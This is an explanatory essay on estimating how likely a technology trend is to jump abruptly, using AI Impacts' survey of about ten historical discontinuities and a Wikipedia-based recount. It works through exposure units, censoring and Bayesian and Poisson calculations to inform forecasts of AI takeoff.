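# Estimating the probability of a jump in a new technology trend from about ten historical cases

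## The record of historical jumps and the forecast it is used for

A technology trend is a series of record values on one metric over time, such as the longest bridge span or the fastest crossing of the Atlantic. Many trends rise in small steps, so a forecaster can extrapolate them to predict the next record fairly closely. Occasionally a trend has a discontinuity, or jump, which is abrupt progress far above what an extrapolation of the past trend would give. For example, the power of the best explosives per unit of weight had increased about fourfold in a thousand years when the first nuclear weapons arrived in 1945 with about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. Researchers know of about ten jumps that were both very large and clear, and forecasters have tried to use them to estimate the probability that a trend that has not yet jumped will do so.

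The natural starting point is a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of past cases. Suppose that 10 of 100 past trends jumped. Someone who knows nothing else about a new trend can begin with a 10% probability that it will jump. This is the prior, the probability before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Now suppose that spending on the new trend has just risen steeply, as it did in 6 of the 10 trends that jumped and 18 of the 90 that did not. Of these 24 trends, 6 jumped, so the probability rises to 6/24, or 25%. This revised probability is the posterior. Real counts are harder to obtain, including the number of past trends and how many of them jumped.

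Most of the counts for technology come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey by the research project AI Impacts, last updated substantially in April 2020. According to Discover Magazine, researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts. The project studied past technologies to get a baseline for judging whether artificial intelligence is likely to jump on its way to human-level ability.

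A dispute about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, underlies that question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one position that takeoff would be gradual and another that it would be rapid. A gradual takeoff would leave societies time to adapt. A rapid one would not require a jump, because AI systems that do AI research could speed up the next round of research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this feedback loop as plausible enough to plan for. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that each step in such a loop would be only a little faster than the last, though the result could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

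A real jump would bring the change in one step, with little warning from the trend. AI Impacts expects that this would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that rivals cannot counter, and more likely that a single deployment of a single system matters enormously. Both outcomes arguably require a large jump, so the case for planning around them depends on how probable a jump is. AI Impacts also argues that if a jump is likely, researchers should study how to prepare for it or get warning of it, and spend less effort on estimating when present trends will reach human level.

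The Google DeepMind paper uses the survey as its base rate for a jump in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is more skeptical of this approach, arguing that historical analogies have limited value because general AI has no precedent.

### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

The researchers first collected examples by asking on Facebook and Quora, taking tips from friends and readers, searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise, and posting a bounty, which Discover Magazine reported as $50 to $500 for a strong case. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* records about ninety suggestions, about fifty of which remained unexamined or unfinished.

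For the cases they investigated, they looked for metrics with usable data. If someone had told them that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, for example, they would have looked for data on hook strength, but also on the yearly cost of hooks or the number of fish one hook could catch. They ignored metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

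They then set a rate of past progress at each data point. They treated a trend as linear unless it curved upward, in which case they usually called it exponential, and they took the average rate between the first and last points of what they judged to be the current trend. They generally counted a stretch of faster growth as a new trend only at its third point, so one surprising record did not by itself raise the past rate used to assess the next one.

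The unit of a jump is years of progress at that earlier rate:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the metric had instead been growing exponentially by a third of a percent a year, which is also two units a year at a level of 600, the jump would be about 81 years.

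Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once does not count as a jump. AI Impacts also excludes first entries as common and uninteresting. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which works out to infinitely many years of progress.

The size of a jump in years is the size of the advance divided by the old rate of progress, so slow trends produce very large numbers. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years, or anything more than a fifth taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* therefore places the tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in all-time records. It places the tower 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest freestanding structures still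 standing at each date, which has many more entries in those centuries.

The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The SS Great Eastern, a passenger steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend in British warships, used in place of a missing series for ships in general. But warship size was growing along something close to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a finite date. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere's independent study, gives 41 years, the time until a longer ship appeared in 1899. This figure measures how long the record stood, so it can differ widely from Grace's without either being wrong.

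AI Impacts labels a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it is worth at least 100. It also labels a jump robust if Katja Grace, one of the survey's primary authors, judged that it lay clearly outside the plausible continuations of the past trend. If the earlier data were noisy, short or sparse, a new point could miss the best-guess line by centuries without being very surprising. Neither the Eiffel Tower nor Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, is among the large robust cases, although the voyage was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic.

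### The ten events

The survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from cotton gins to particle accelerators. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more in 20 of the trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large, and only 14 of those were also robust. The 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

The 14 jumps came from ten events, where an event is the development that causes a jump. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times because the researchers tracked three series of structure heights that are identical until much later. The Great Eastern counts twice, for tonnage and for displacement, as does the 1919 flight across the Atlantic, for passengers and for military payloads. Grace finds the number of events more interesting than the number of jumps, since anyone can define as many near-duplicate trends as they like; the number of jumps means more as a fraction of the trends examined.

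The sizes below come from the survey's main page and from its case studies, among them AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*.

| Event | Date | Metric | Approximate jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Structure height | 9,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship tonnage and displacement | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
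| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 (payloads) |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 7,000 |
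| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The cases are an odd collection. Nuclear weapons followed a recent discovery in physics and an enormous research programme. The Great Eastern, as far as Grace can tell, existed because Brunel thought the ship would be good. It never filled its holds, and ran at a loss for years before a new owner used it to lay the second telegraph cable. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, shot about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was around one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it. If so, the jump may reflect demand more than technical progress.

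The jump in speed that came with transatlantic flight was largely due to a threshold in range. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already manage about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But aeroplanes lacked the range to cross until 1919, and they had kept getting faster in the meantime, so the record rose all at once. Ballistic missiles are a purer case of a threshold, because a missile coasts for most of its flight and must travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic at all. Grace observes that anyone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted this jump, although extrapolating the Atlantic record alone would have missed it.

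Grace had corrected enough errors in the data to expect more, and would not have been surprised to see one or two entries change, but would have been surprised by a gain or loss of more than three. Even one or two is a noticeable share of a list of ten. The list also depends heavily on judgements of robustness, which exclude 25 of the 39 large jumps.

Some famous inventions did not qualify. Penicillin produced no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which fell most steeply slightly before the drug was broadly used. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably a moderate jump in cotton cleaned per person per day, but the data are poor. The printing press changed the growth rate of book production, but the earlier record has only one point every fifty or hundred years, so a departure of a century from that trend is hardly remarkable.

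### Why the 32% is too high

People proposed cases because they looked abrupt, and the researchers then chose metrics partly for the same reason. AI Impacts describes the sample as heavily skewed toward large jumps, and says the aim was to learn how easy such jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise. The researchers therefore call the frequency "a loose upper bound" for similar technological trends. The frequency could also be too low, because they examined only a limited period for some trends and may have missed jumps outside it, but the selection of cases is the larger worry when applying the 32% to an ordinary trend. Using a rate per year or per unit of progress, as AI Impacts also does, does not remove this selection bias, and neither does separating the kinds of metric that jumped often from those that did not.

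When its survey was unfinished and it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". By 2020 Grace thought they were more common than she had before, though still not that common. Early on, many promising suggestions had turned out to show smooth progress, which Grace took as a sign that jumps were rare. The team later came across a good number of jumps where it had not been looking for them, which suggested that its deliberate searches had been poor at finding them. It also found many of the less remarkable, non-robust cases by measuring more systematically.

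### A second count, from a Wikipedia list

Sempere had seen the selection problem in the study of the Great Eastern. The ship had come up because it was surprising, so it was weak evidence of how common such surprises are. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* proposes working through an existing Wikipedia list instead. Sempere later did much the same with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology. The list's compilers were presumably not looking for jumps.

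Sempere quickly read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged that its history plausibly contained a jump in 19 cases, perhaps did in 13, and probably did not in 18. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) seemed to have had a big jump: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA).

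This removes the worst of the selection bias but introduces other problems. Wikipedia's editors write histories of technologies that succeeded, so the list probably under-represents those that failed. Without a measured trend, a dramatic invention is also easy to mistake for a jump. One reader objected to the entry for transistors, by which Sempere meant the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. Computing power per dollar had improved at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

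Sempere allowed for this by assuming that a third of the twelve would qualify as large and robust if someone investigated them as thoroughly as AI Impacts did. That gives about four technologies in 50, or 8%, and a headline range of 8% to 24%. Sempere thought that requiring robustness excluded real jumps with poor records, such as printing, so the low end is not simply the more careful estimate.

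An AI Impacts researcher replied with a way to interpret the calculation. Suggestions in the survey went through a series of filters, and 32% is roughly the share of strong candidates that passed the last filters. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 × 0.32, or about 8%.

The researcher also checked the assumed third against the eight cases that both studies had covered. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps and one as a possible medium-sized jump. AI Impacts had found three of the eight discontinuous, all large and robust. Without the possible medium-sized jump, the share is three in seven, or 43%, which would raise the estimate from about four technologies in 50 to about five.

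Sempere was not concerned by the difference, because eight cases are so few. If the true share were 32%, the chance of exactly three successes in eight would be 27%, and the chance of exactly two would be 28%. The overlap is therefore consistent with the assumption, but it would be nearly as consistent with many others.

The researcher's second doubt was about the breadth of the 50 entries. Robotics, for example, includes many technologies, while condoms are a narrow field. A broad field could easily contain a jump somewhere even if jumps in any particular technology were very rare, so the rate for a single technology might be well below the rate for the list. Sempere sorted the entries by breadth and found big jumps in five of the 21 broad fields and seven of the 29 narrower ones, 24% in each group. Medium-sized jumps were more common in broad fields, at 29% against 10%, which gives the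 doubt some support. Either way, the 8% is the chance of a large, robust jump at some point in a technology's whole history, and only part of that probability applies to a particular decade or to the moment when AI reaches human level.

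## Defining the event and choosing the unit of exposure

To turn a count of jumps into a rate, researchers must divide it by exposure, the amount of opportunity for a jump that they observed. Crash rates, for example, can be calculated per driver, per year or per mile, and someone who drives very long distances may have a high rate per year but a low rate per mile. For technologies, the exposure can be measured in trends, years, new records or progress. AI Impacts published a rate in each of these units for the same large, robust jumps, and the rates lead to forecasts between 1% and 32% for the same trend.

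### Four rates from the same jumps

AI Impacts reports that 32% of trends had at least one large, robust jump, and that the average trend had 0.001 such jumps per year. On average, these jumps made up 1.4% of a trend's new data points and 14% of its total progress.

Suppose a forecaster plans to follow a trend in AI for ten years and expects 20 new records in that time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one large, robust jump is about 1%. At 1.4% per record, the chance that none of the 20 is a jump is 0.986 to the 20th power, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of at least one.

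| Unit of exposure | Published rate | Applied to this trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.1% | 1 − 0.999^10 | 1% |
| New record | 1.4% | 1 − 0.986^20 | 25% |
| Progress | 14% | Any given stretch of progress | 14% |
| Trend | 32% | The whole period examined | Up to 32% |

The bias in how people chose the trends probably inflates all four rates, but it does not explain why they differ so much.

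The gap between 1% and 25% comes from how often records are set. A trend with a 0.1% chance of a jump per year and a 1.4% chance per record has roughly one record every 14 years. The AI trend in the example has one every six months, which is 28 times as often. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether the chance of a jump depends on the time elapsed or on the number of records. If jumps are caused by wars, rich backers and discoveries in physics, which occur regardless of how often records are set, the yearly rate is the better guide, because more frequent records only divide the same progress into smaller steps. The rate per record is better if each record is a new attempt with its own chance of going far beyond the last one.

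AI probably lies somewhere between these cases. AI research involves far more money and far more attempts per year than nineteenth-century bridge building did, so the yearly rate is likely too low. The rate per record has a worse problem, because the number of records depends on who is keeping them. If a public leaderboard registered a slightly better system every week, the same ten years would contain about 520 records, and the formula would give a 99.9% chance of a large jump even though the technology was the same. The rate per record is usable only if the forecaster counts records about as coarsely as they were counted in the historical series, for example by counting each new generation of models once.

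The 14% figure applies to questions about a level of progress, not a date. Grace describes it as the chance that a given level of progress arises in a large, robust jump. If jumps cover 14% of the distance a trend travels, a level chosen at random along the way has a 14% chance of falling inside one. This figure is the closest match to the question of whether AI will reach human level in a jump, and it does not depend on how fast the trend is moving. It does assume that the trend will reach human level, and that jumps are not especially likely or unlikely there.

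The share also depends on the scale. Nuclear weapons raised the power of the best explosives, per unit of weight, from about twice that of TNT to 4,500 times. On an ordinary scale, that step is nearly all the progress in the series, which began at about half the power of TNT. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, it is about 85%. The scale matters much less for the average over all the trends, where the share is 14% on the ordinary scale and 16% on the logarithmic one.

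The 32% is the share of trends that had a jump at any point in the history AI Impacts examined. That history ranges from a few years for an image recognition contest to about 12,000 years for tall structures, so the figure is not a probability for any fixed period. It can serve as an upper limit for a ten-year forecast, but using it as the forecast itself treats ten years as equivalent to a trend's whole history.

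### Averaging over trends or over years

Even the yearly rate can be calculated in two ways. AI Impacts got 0.1% by dividing each trend's jumps by its years, then averaging the results over the trends where it seemed reasonable to compare them. The other way is to divide the total number of jumps by the total number of years.

Averaging the trends' yearly jump rates gives each trend the same weight, while pooling their jumps and years gives each year the same weight, so the longest series dominate. In the survey, the series of tallest structures contains one large, robust jump in about 12,000 years, or 0.008% a year. The series of superconducting temperatures contains one in the 82 years from 1911 to 1993, or 1.2% a year. The average of the two rates is about 0.6% a year, but the pooled rate is two jumps in about 12,082 years, or 0.017% a year, because the structures supply more than 99%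 of the years.

AI Impacts puts the pooled rate at around 0.02% a year and warns that it depends heavily on how often a series starts with thousands of years of poor data. AI Impacts does not specify which jumps this figure counts. If it counts the 14 large, robust ones, it implies about 70,000 years of exposure across all the trends. If it counts all 88 jumps of ten years or more, it implies about 440,000 years, and the pooled rate for the large, robust ones would be 0.003%. The higher total is possible because the altitude data alone start with a thrown rock in 350,000 BC.

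Researchers could have found a jump in hardly any of those years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) notes that chimpanzees throw rocks, so humans have probably always done so, and a good throw reaches about 25 metres. In 1280, an exploding gunpowder store sent debris up an estimated 2.5 kilometres. Kites may also have reached one or two kilometres at an early date. Any of these advances might have been a jump, but records from before the late 1700s are hard or impossible to find. The researchers therefore looked for jumps only from 1783, when a run of hot air balloon records begins, and used the earlier entries to get a rough trend.

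The years before 1783 could therefore add to the exposure but not to the count of jumps. Including them gives the altitude series one large, robust jump in about 352,000 years, while excluding them gives one in about 240 years, or 0.4% a year, a rate more than a thousand times as high. In shorter series, too, exposure should be counted only from when jumps could first be assessed. AI Impacts did not assess a point as a possible jump if there were fewer than two earlier points to compare it with, or if earlier data were probably missing.

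A rough correction is to ignore everything before 1800. That removes only the three jumps from the Pyramid of Djoser and leaves 11. If the researchers had followed all 38 trends from 1800 to 2020, the exposure would be 8,360 years and the pooled rate 0.13% a year. They followed many trends for less time, so the true rate is higher. With the earlier millennia excluded, pooling no longer gives a much lower rate than averaging, and 0.1% a year looks like a reasonable order of magnitude for trends like those in the survey.

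### Waiting times and the technologies that never jumped

Sempere calculated a yearly rate differently, using the 50 technologies from the Wikipedia list. For those that seemed to have had a big jump, Sempere measured the time from the technology's first mention to the jump. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. Sempere considered this wait too long to be informative, because the histories of printing, aluminium and aviation go back many centuries or even millennia.

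Sempere then left out printing, whose jump came in 1450, and counted the years for each of the other 11 technologies from 1750, or from its own beginning if that was later. The average wait for a jump fell to 88 years, a rate of about 1% a year. Changing the starting date raised the rate about twelvefold.

Another problem with the 1% is that the average includes only the 11 technologies that jumped and leaves out the waits of those that have not. Statisticians call these missing cases censored because observation stopped before the event happened, so the full wait is known only to be at least as long as the time observed. A medical trial would make the same mistake if it estimated survival only from the patients who had died by the end.

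The error can be very large. Suppose a great many technologies each have a 0.01% chance of jumping in any year, and someone watches them all for 176 years. Fewer than 2% will jump, at times spread almost evenly over the period, so their average wait will be about 88 years. Inverting that average would give a rate of about 1% a year, about a hundred times too high, because the average depends on the length of the observation and hardly at all on the rate. Sempere's 11 waits run from 13 to 163 years and are spread fairly evenly, much as in this example.

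The usual remedy is to divide the number of jumps by the total waiting time, including waits that did not end in a jump. The 11 waits that ended in a jump add up to 969 years. The other 39 waits belong to the 38 technologies without a big jump and to printing, which had no further one after 1750. Their lengths have to be assumed. If each lasted 150 years, they add 5,850 years, and the rate is 11 jumps in about 6,800 years, or 0.16% a year. The rate would be 0.23% if each lasted 100 years and 0.10% if each lasted 250.

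Sempere meant the 1% only for technologies that jump at some point, and multiplied it by the roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump to get about 0.1% a year. This deals with much of the censoring. The 0.16% counts all big jumps, but Sempere assumed that only a third of them were large and robust. Counting only that third lowers the 0.16% to about 0.05%, which can be fairly compared with Sempere's 0.1%.

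The remaining factor of two comes from how exposure is counted. Multiplying the share of technologies that jumped by the inverse of their average wait is equivalent to giving every technology on the list 88 years of exposure, including those that have gone much longer without a jump. Using 150 years for the technologies that have not jumped gives a lower rate.

Both methods also treat the chance as constant from year to year. Sempere warned against assuming this, since there might be a minimum wait after an invention, or the chance might differ between the inventor's generation and later ones. Eleven waits are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

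### A century of progress on a fast trend

All of these rates are for jumps of some minimum size, and for AI that size is a bigger difficulty than the choice of exposure. A jump counts as large if it equals a century of progress, but technologies improve at different speeds, as *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes for costs. A century of progress is a factor of 2.7 on a metric that improves by 1% a year, nearly 14,000 on one that improves by 10% a year, and about 10^60 (200 doublings) on one that doubles every six months.

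There may be no room for such a jump. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that feedback loops in AI development could raise effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. At one doubling every six months, even 30 orders of magnitude is only about 50 years of progress. There is even less room for a jump on a test with a maximum score of 100%.

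The historical jumps would look very different on a trend that fast. The table below shows how many years of progress six of the advances would each have represented, given their size, if the metric had been doubling every six months. The figures would be smaller if they accounted for the time since the previous record.

| Event | New record as a multiple of the old one | Jump as measured (years) | Worth at a six-month doubling time (years) |
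|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 4.8 | 9,000 | 1.1 |
| SS Great Eastern | 5 | 400 | 1.2 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 4 | 351 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2,250 | 7,000 | 5.6 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 35 | 500 | 2.6 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 3 | 140 | 0.8 |

On a fast AI metric, even a jump as large as the one from nuclear weapons would equal less than ten years of progress, the survey's threshold for a moderate jump. A 100-year jump on such a metric would require a multiple with no precedent, so its probability is close to zero, whatever rate of jumps a forecaster takes from the 38 trends. A fivefold leap in AI capability could matter a great deal, but it would be too small to count as a jump in the survey.

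The same effect may already be present in the historical data. Grace notes that seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps, including moderate ones, had happened by 1960. Research has expanded enormously since then, so one might have expected more jumps. They may have become rarer because many trends now move faster, which makes it harder to cover ten or a hundred years of progress at once. With nine events, the decline could also be chance.

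The ten-year threshold also weakens the evidence from the two AI trends in the survey, computer chess and image recognition, neither of which had a jump that large. Progress in chess was so smooth that a point in 2008 only four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. For image recognition, AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 contest. These findings count against a ten-year jump, but a jump large enough to worry forecasters today could have fallen below the threshold.

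### The event that takeoff forecasters have in mind

A jump in one metric may not appear in a slightly different one. The altitude reached by any man-made object has had six jumps of more than ten years since 1783, four of them large. For the altitude reached by a person, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds only one since 1800: Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, which was 23 years ahead of the trend. Forecasters of AI takeoff also have to choose a metric, and most do not choose a technical one.

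*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* uses a common definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A report from Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff by how long AI takes to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them.

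The choice between such measures can decide whether a takeoff counts as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until just before it becomes transformative. This takeoff would look slow if measured by the technology and fast if measured by world output. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* goes further and tentatively predicts that smooth takeoffs would be faster on average than sharp ones, because AI would help develop better AI throughout. In a sharp takeoff, people would tend to apply AI seriously to its own development only towards the end.

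Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* does use years of progress in its forecast. It models a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software. The model gives about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into a year or less, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months or less are about 40% and 10%.

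These numbers resemble the survey's, but they refer to a different event. Ten years of progress in one year would be a jump of nine years after subtracting the elapsed time, just under the threshold for a moderate jump. It would count as a jump only if all of it arrived in a single record. If it arrived in monthly improvements, each one could be less than a year ahead of the old trend, and the survey's method would find no jump. A low rate of historical jumps is therefore no reason to doubt a forecast like Forethought's, and a high rate would support it only weakly.

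### A change in growth rate as the event

Forethought's model describes something closer to a change in the growth rate, and the survey has some data on that too. Grace counted 15 of the 38 trends (39%) as having at least one relatively sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made the counts "at a glance" and cautions that they may be a bit off.

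Some of the changes in the rate of progress were very large. After the discovery of the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that set an airspeed record in 1956, was only 19 years ahead of the trend, but the record then rose by 129 miles per hour each year instead of 16. The output of books had been doubling every 104 years, and shortly after the printing press it was doubling every 43. Light intensity had been growing by about half a percent a year, then grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years.

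Sharp changes in growth rate were also much more common in the trends that jumped. At least 14 of the 20 trends with a jump of at least ten years (70%) had a sharp change in growth, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a jump. Grace infers that, if the relationship is real, seeing a jump should greatly raise the expected chance of further fast progress.

Part of the relationship probably comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Imagine a metric that has long risen by one unit a year, with a new record every ten years. Just after one record, progress speeds up to 20 units a year. The next record, ten years later, is 200 units higher. That is 200 years of progress at the earlier rate, so it counts as a jump of 190 years, even though the metric only began to climb more steeply and nobody recorded the points in between. AI Impacts measures this record against the old rate because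 it waits for a third point before starting a new trend. If there had been a record every year, the first one after the change would have been only 19 years ahead.

Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. Yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of the average rate across the whole series, because each followed so soon after the last. The data show several moderate jumps only if the series is split into separate trends.

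A speed-up in AI would probably look more like the land speed record than like the pyramids, because AI developers set new records so often. Suppose a metric that doubles every six months begins to double every month, with a new record each month. The first new record is only five months ahead of the old trend. After a year, the metric has doubled 12 times, which would have taken six years at the earlier rate. The survey's method would never find a ten-year jump.

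A forecaster who prefers this event needs a stricter test than looking at a graph. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes a definition for AI in which the growth rate itself must accelerate. This excludes some curves that rise faster than an exponential. For example, t·e^(kt) outgrows e^(kt), but its growth rate, k + 1/t, falls over time. The definition also allows for abrupt transitions, so a jump and a period of acceleration can occur together.

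As a base rate, the 39% has the same selection bias as the 32% and is not tied to a time period. It also leaves out how long the faster growth lasted. Starting with the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians built five pyramids in about a hundred years, each the tallest yet, but the height record then stood for nearly four thousand years. A usable forecast would have to specify how much faster the trend must become, for how long and by what date. Someone would then have to recount the 38 trends using that definition.

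## Stating how precisely ten events fix a rate

A forecaster will have few jumps to count, whichever kind they choose, and small counts vary a lot by chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin often give three or seven heads. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. Two standard calculations measure it, one for a share of trends and one for a number of events over time.

### The share of trends that jump

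Suppose for now that every trend has the same unknown probability p of containing a large, robust jump, and that trends jump independently. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value of p before counting any cases. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior. It has parameters a and b, mean a/(a + b), and density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

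The probability that S trends jump and F trends do not is proportional to p^S × (1−p)^F. Multiplying this by the prior gives another Beta distribution, with S added to the first parameter and F to the second:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + S, b + F)

The prior's parameters therefore act like counts of imaginary earlier trends. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 trends and none in the other 26, so the posterior is Beta(13, 27). Its mean is 13/40, or 32.5%, and there is a 95% probability that p lies between 19% and 48%. Sempere's estimate of four technologies in 50 gives Beta(5, 47), with a mean of 9.6% and a 95% interval from 3% to 19%.

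Many people would instead take the observed share p of n cases and add or subtract 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1−p)/n. This gives 17% to 46% for the 38 trends and 0.5% to 15.5% for the 50 technologies. The method assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which fits small counts poorly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated exams for language models. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did much better, but the simulation favoured them by drawing the true accuracies from that same uniform distribution.

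The bell-curve method fails when the count is zero. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped, so the method would estimate a rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The Beta calculation gives a mean of 25% and an interval from 1% to 71%, which better reflects how little two trends can show. But the 25% depends heavily on the uniform prior, which has a mean of 50%.

The uniform prior is also only one candidate for a neutral starting point. Another is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives consistent answers whether the forecaster works with probabilities or odds. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who called Bayesian inference without prior information "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference".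 Switching to the Jeffreys prior makes little difference for the larger samples, moving the mean from 32.5% to 32.1% for the 38 trends and from 9.6% to 8.8% for the 50 technologies. For the two AI trends, the mean falls from 25% to 17%.

### A count of events over time

The usual model for a count over time is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the expected number in T years is λT, and the probability of exactly S events is e^(−λT) × (λT)^S / S!.

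AI Impacts found ten events. The 95% interval for the true expected count runs from 4.8 to 18.4, or from about half the observed count to nearly twice it. Ten or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time if the expected count were 4.8, and ten or fewer would be equally rare if it were 18.4.

The same calculation gives an interval from 0.07% to 0.24% for the earlier estimate of 0.13% a year, which came from 11 jumps in 8,360 years since 1800. Over ten years, the chance of a jump would be between 0.7% and 2.3%.

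The Bayesian version uses a Gamma prior for λ, with a shape α and a rate β. Its mean is α/β, and the update is again an addition:

Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + S, β + T)

Here α acts like a number of imaginary events and β like the number of imaginary years in which they occurred. The chance of no event in the next t years, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about λ, is (1 + t/β)^(−α), where α and β are the updated values.

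### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

Forecasters often use a shortcut called Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in n trials, it estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as (S + 1)/(n + 2). This is the mean of the Beta posterior under a uniform prior, so the 13/40 above is an example.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. From about 5,000 years of daily sunrises, he calculated a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise the next day, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). He acknowledged that the calculation left out everything astronomers knew about the solar system. *A Natural Law of Succession* reports that critics have faulted the rule both for giving new events too much probability and for giving them too little.

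Laplace's rule can count each day as a trial when predicting sunrises, but technological jumps have no natural unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show why this matters with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Another treats it as ten yearly trials. The chance of ten more years without an earthquake is then 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, or 11/21, which leaves a 48% chance of an earthquake. Dividing the years into months or days brings the answer closer to 50%.

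The seismologists disagree because they began with different priors. Before anyone looks at the record, the chance of an earthquake in a decade is 50% under a uniform prior on the chance per decade and 91% under a uniform prior on the chance per year.

Sevilla and Erdil instead treat time as continuous and use a prior for λ proportional to 1/λ. This prior gives the same weight to rates between 0.1% and 1% as to rates between 1% and 10%, and it keeps its form if the unit changes from years to months. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, but updating it on at least one event gives a Gamma distribution with shape S and rate T.

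If there have been no events, the formula breaks down and implies that there will never be one. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event, and for consistency they do so even when real events have occurred. For a fixed period of observation, the chance of no event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

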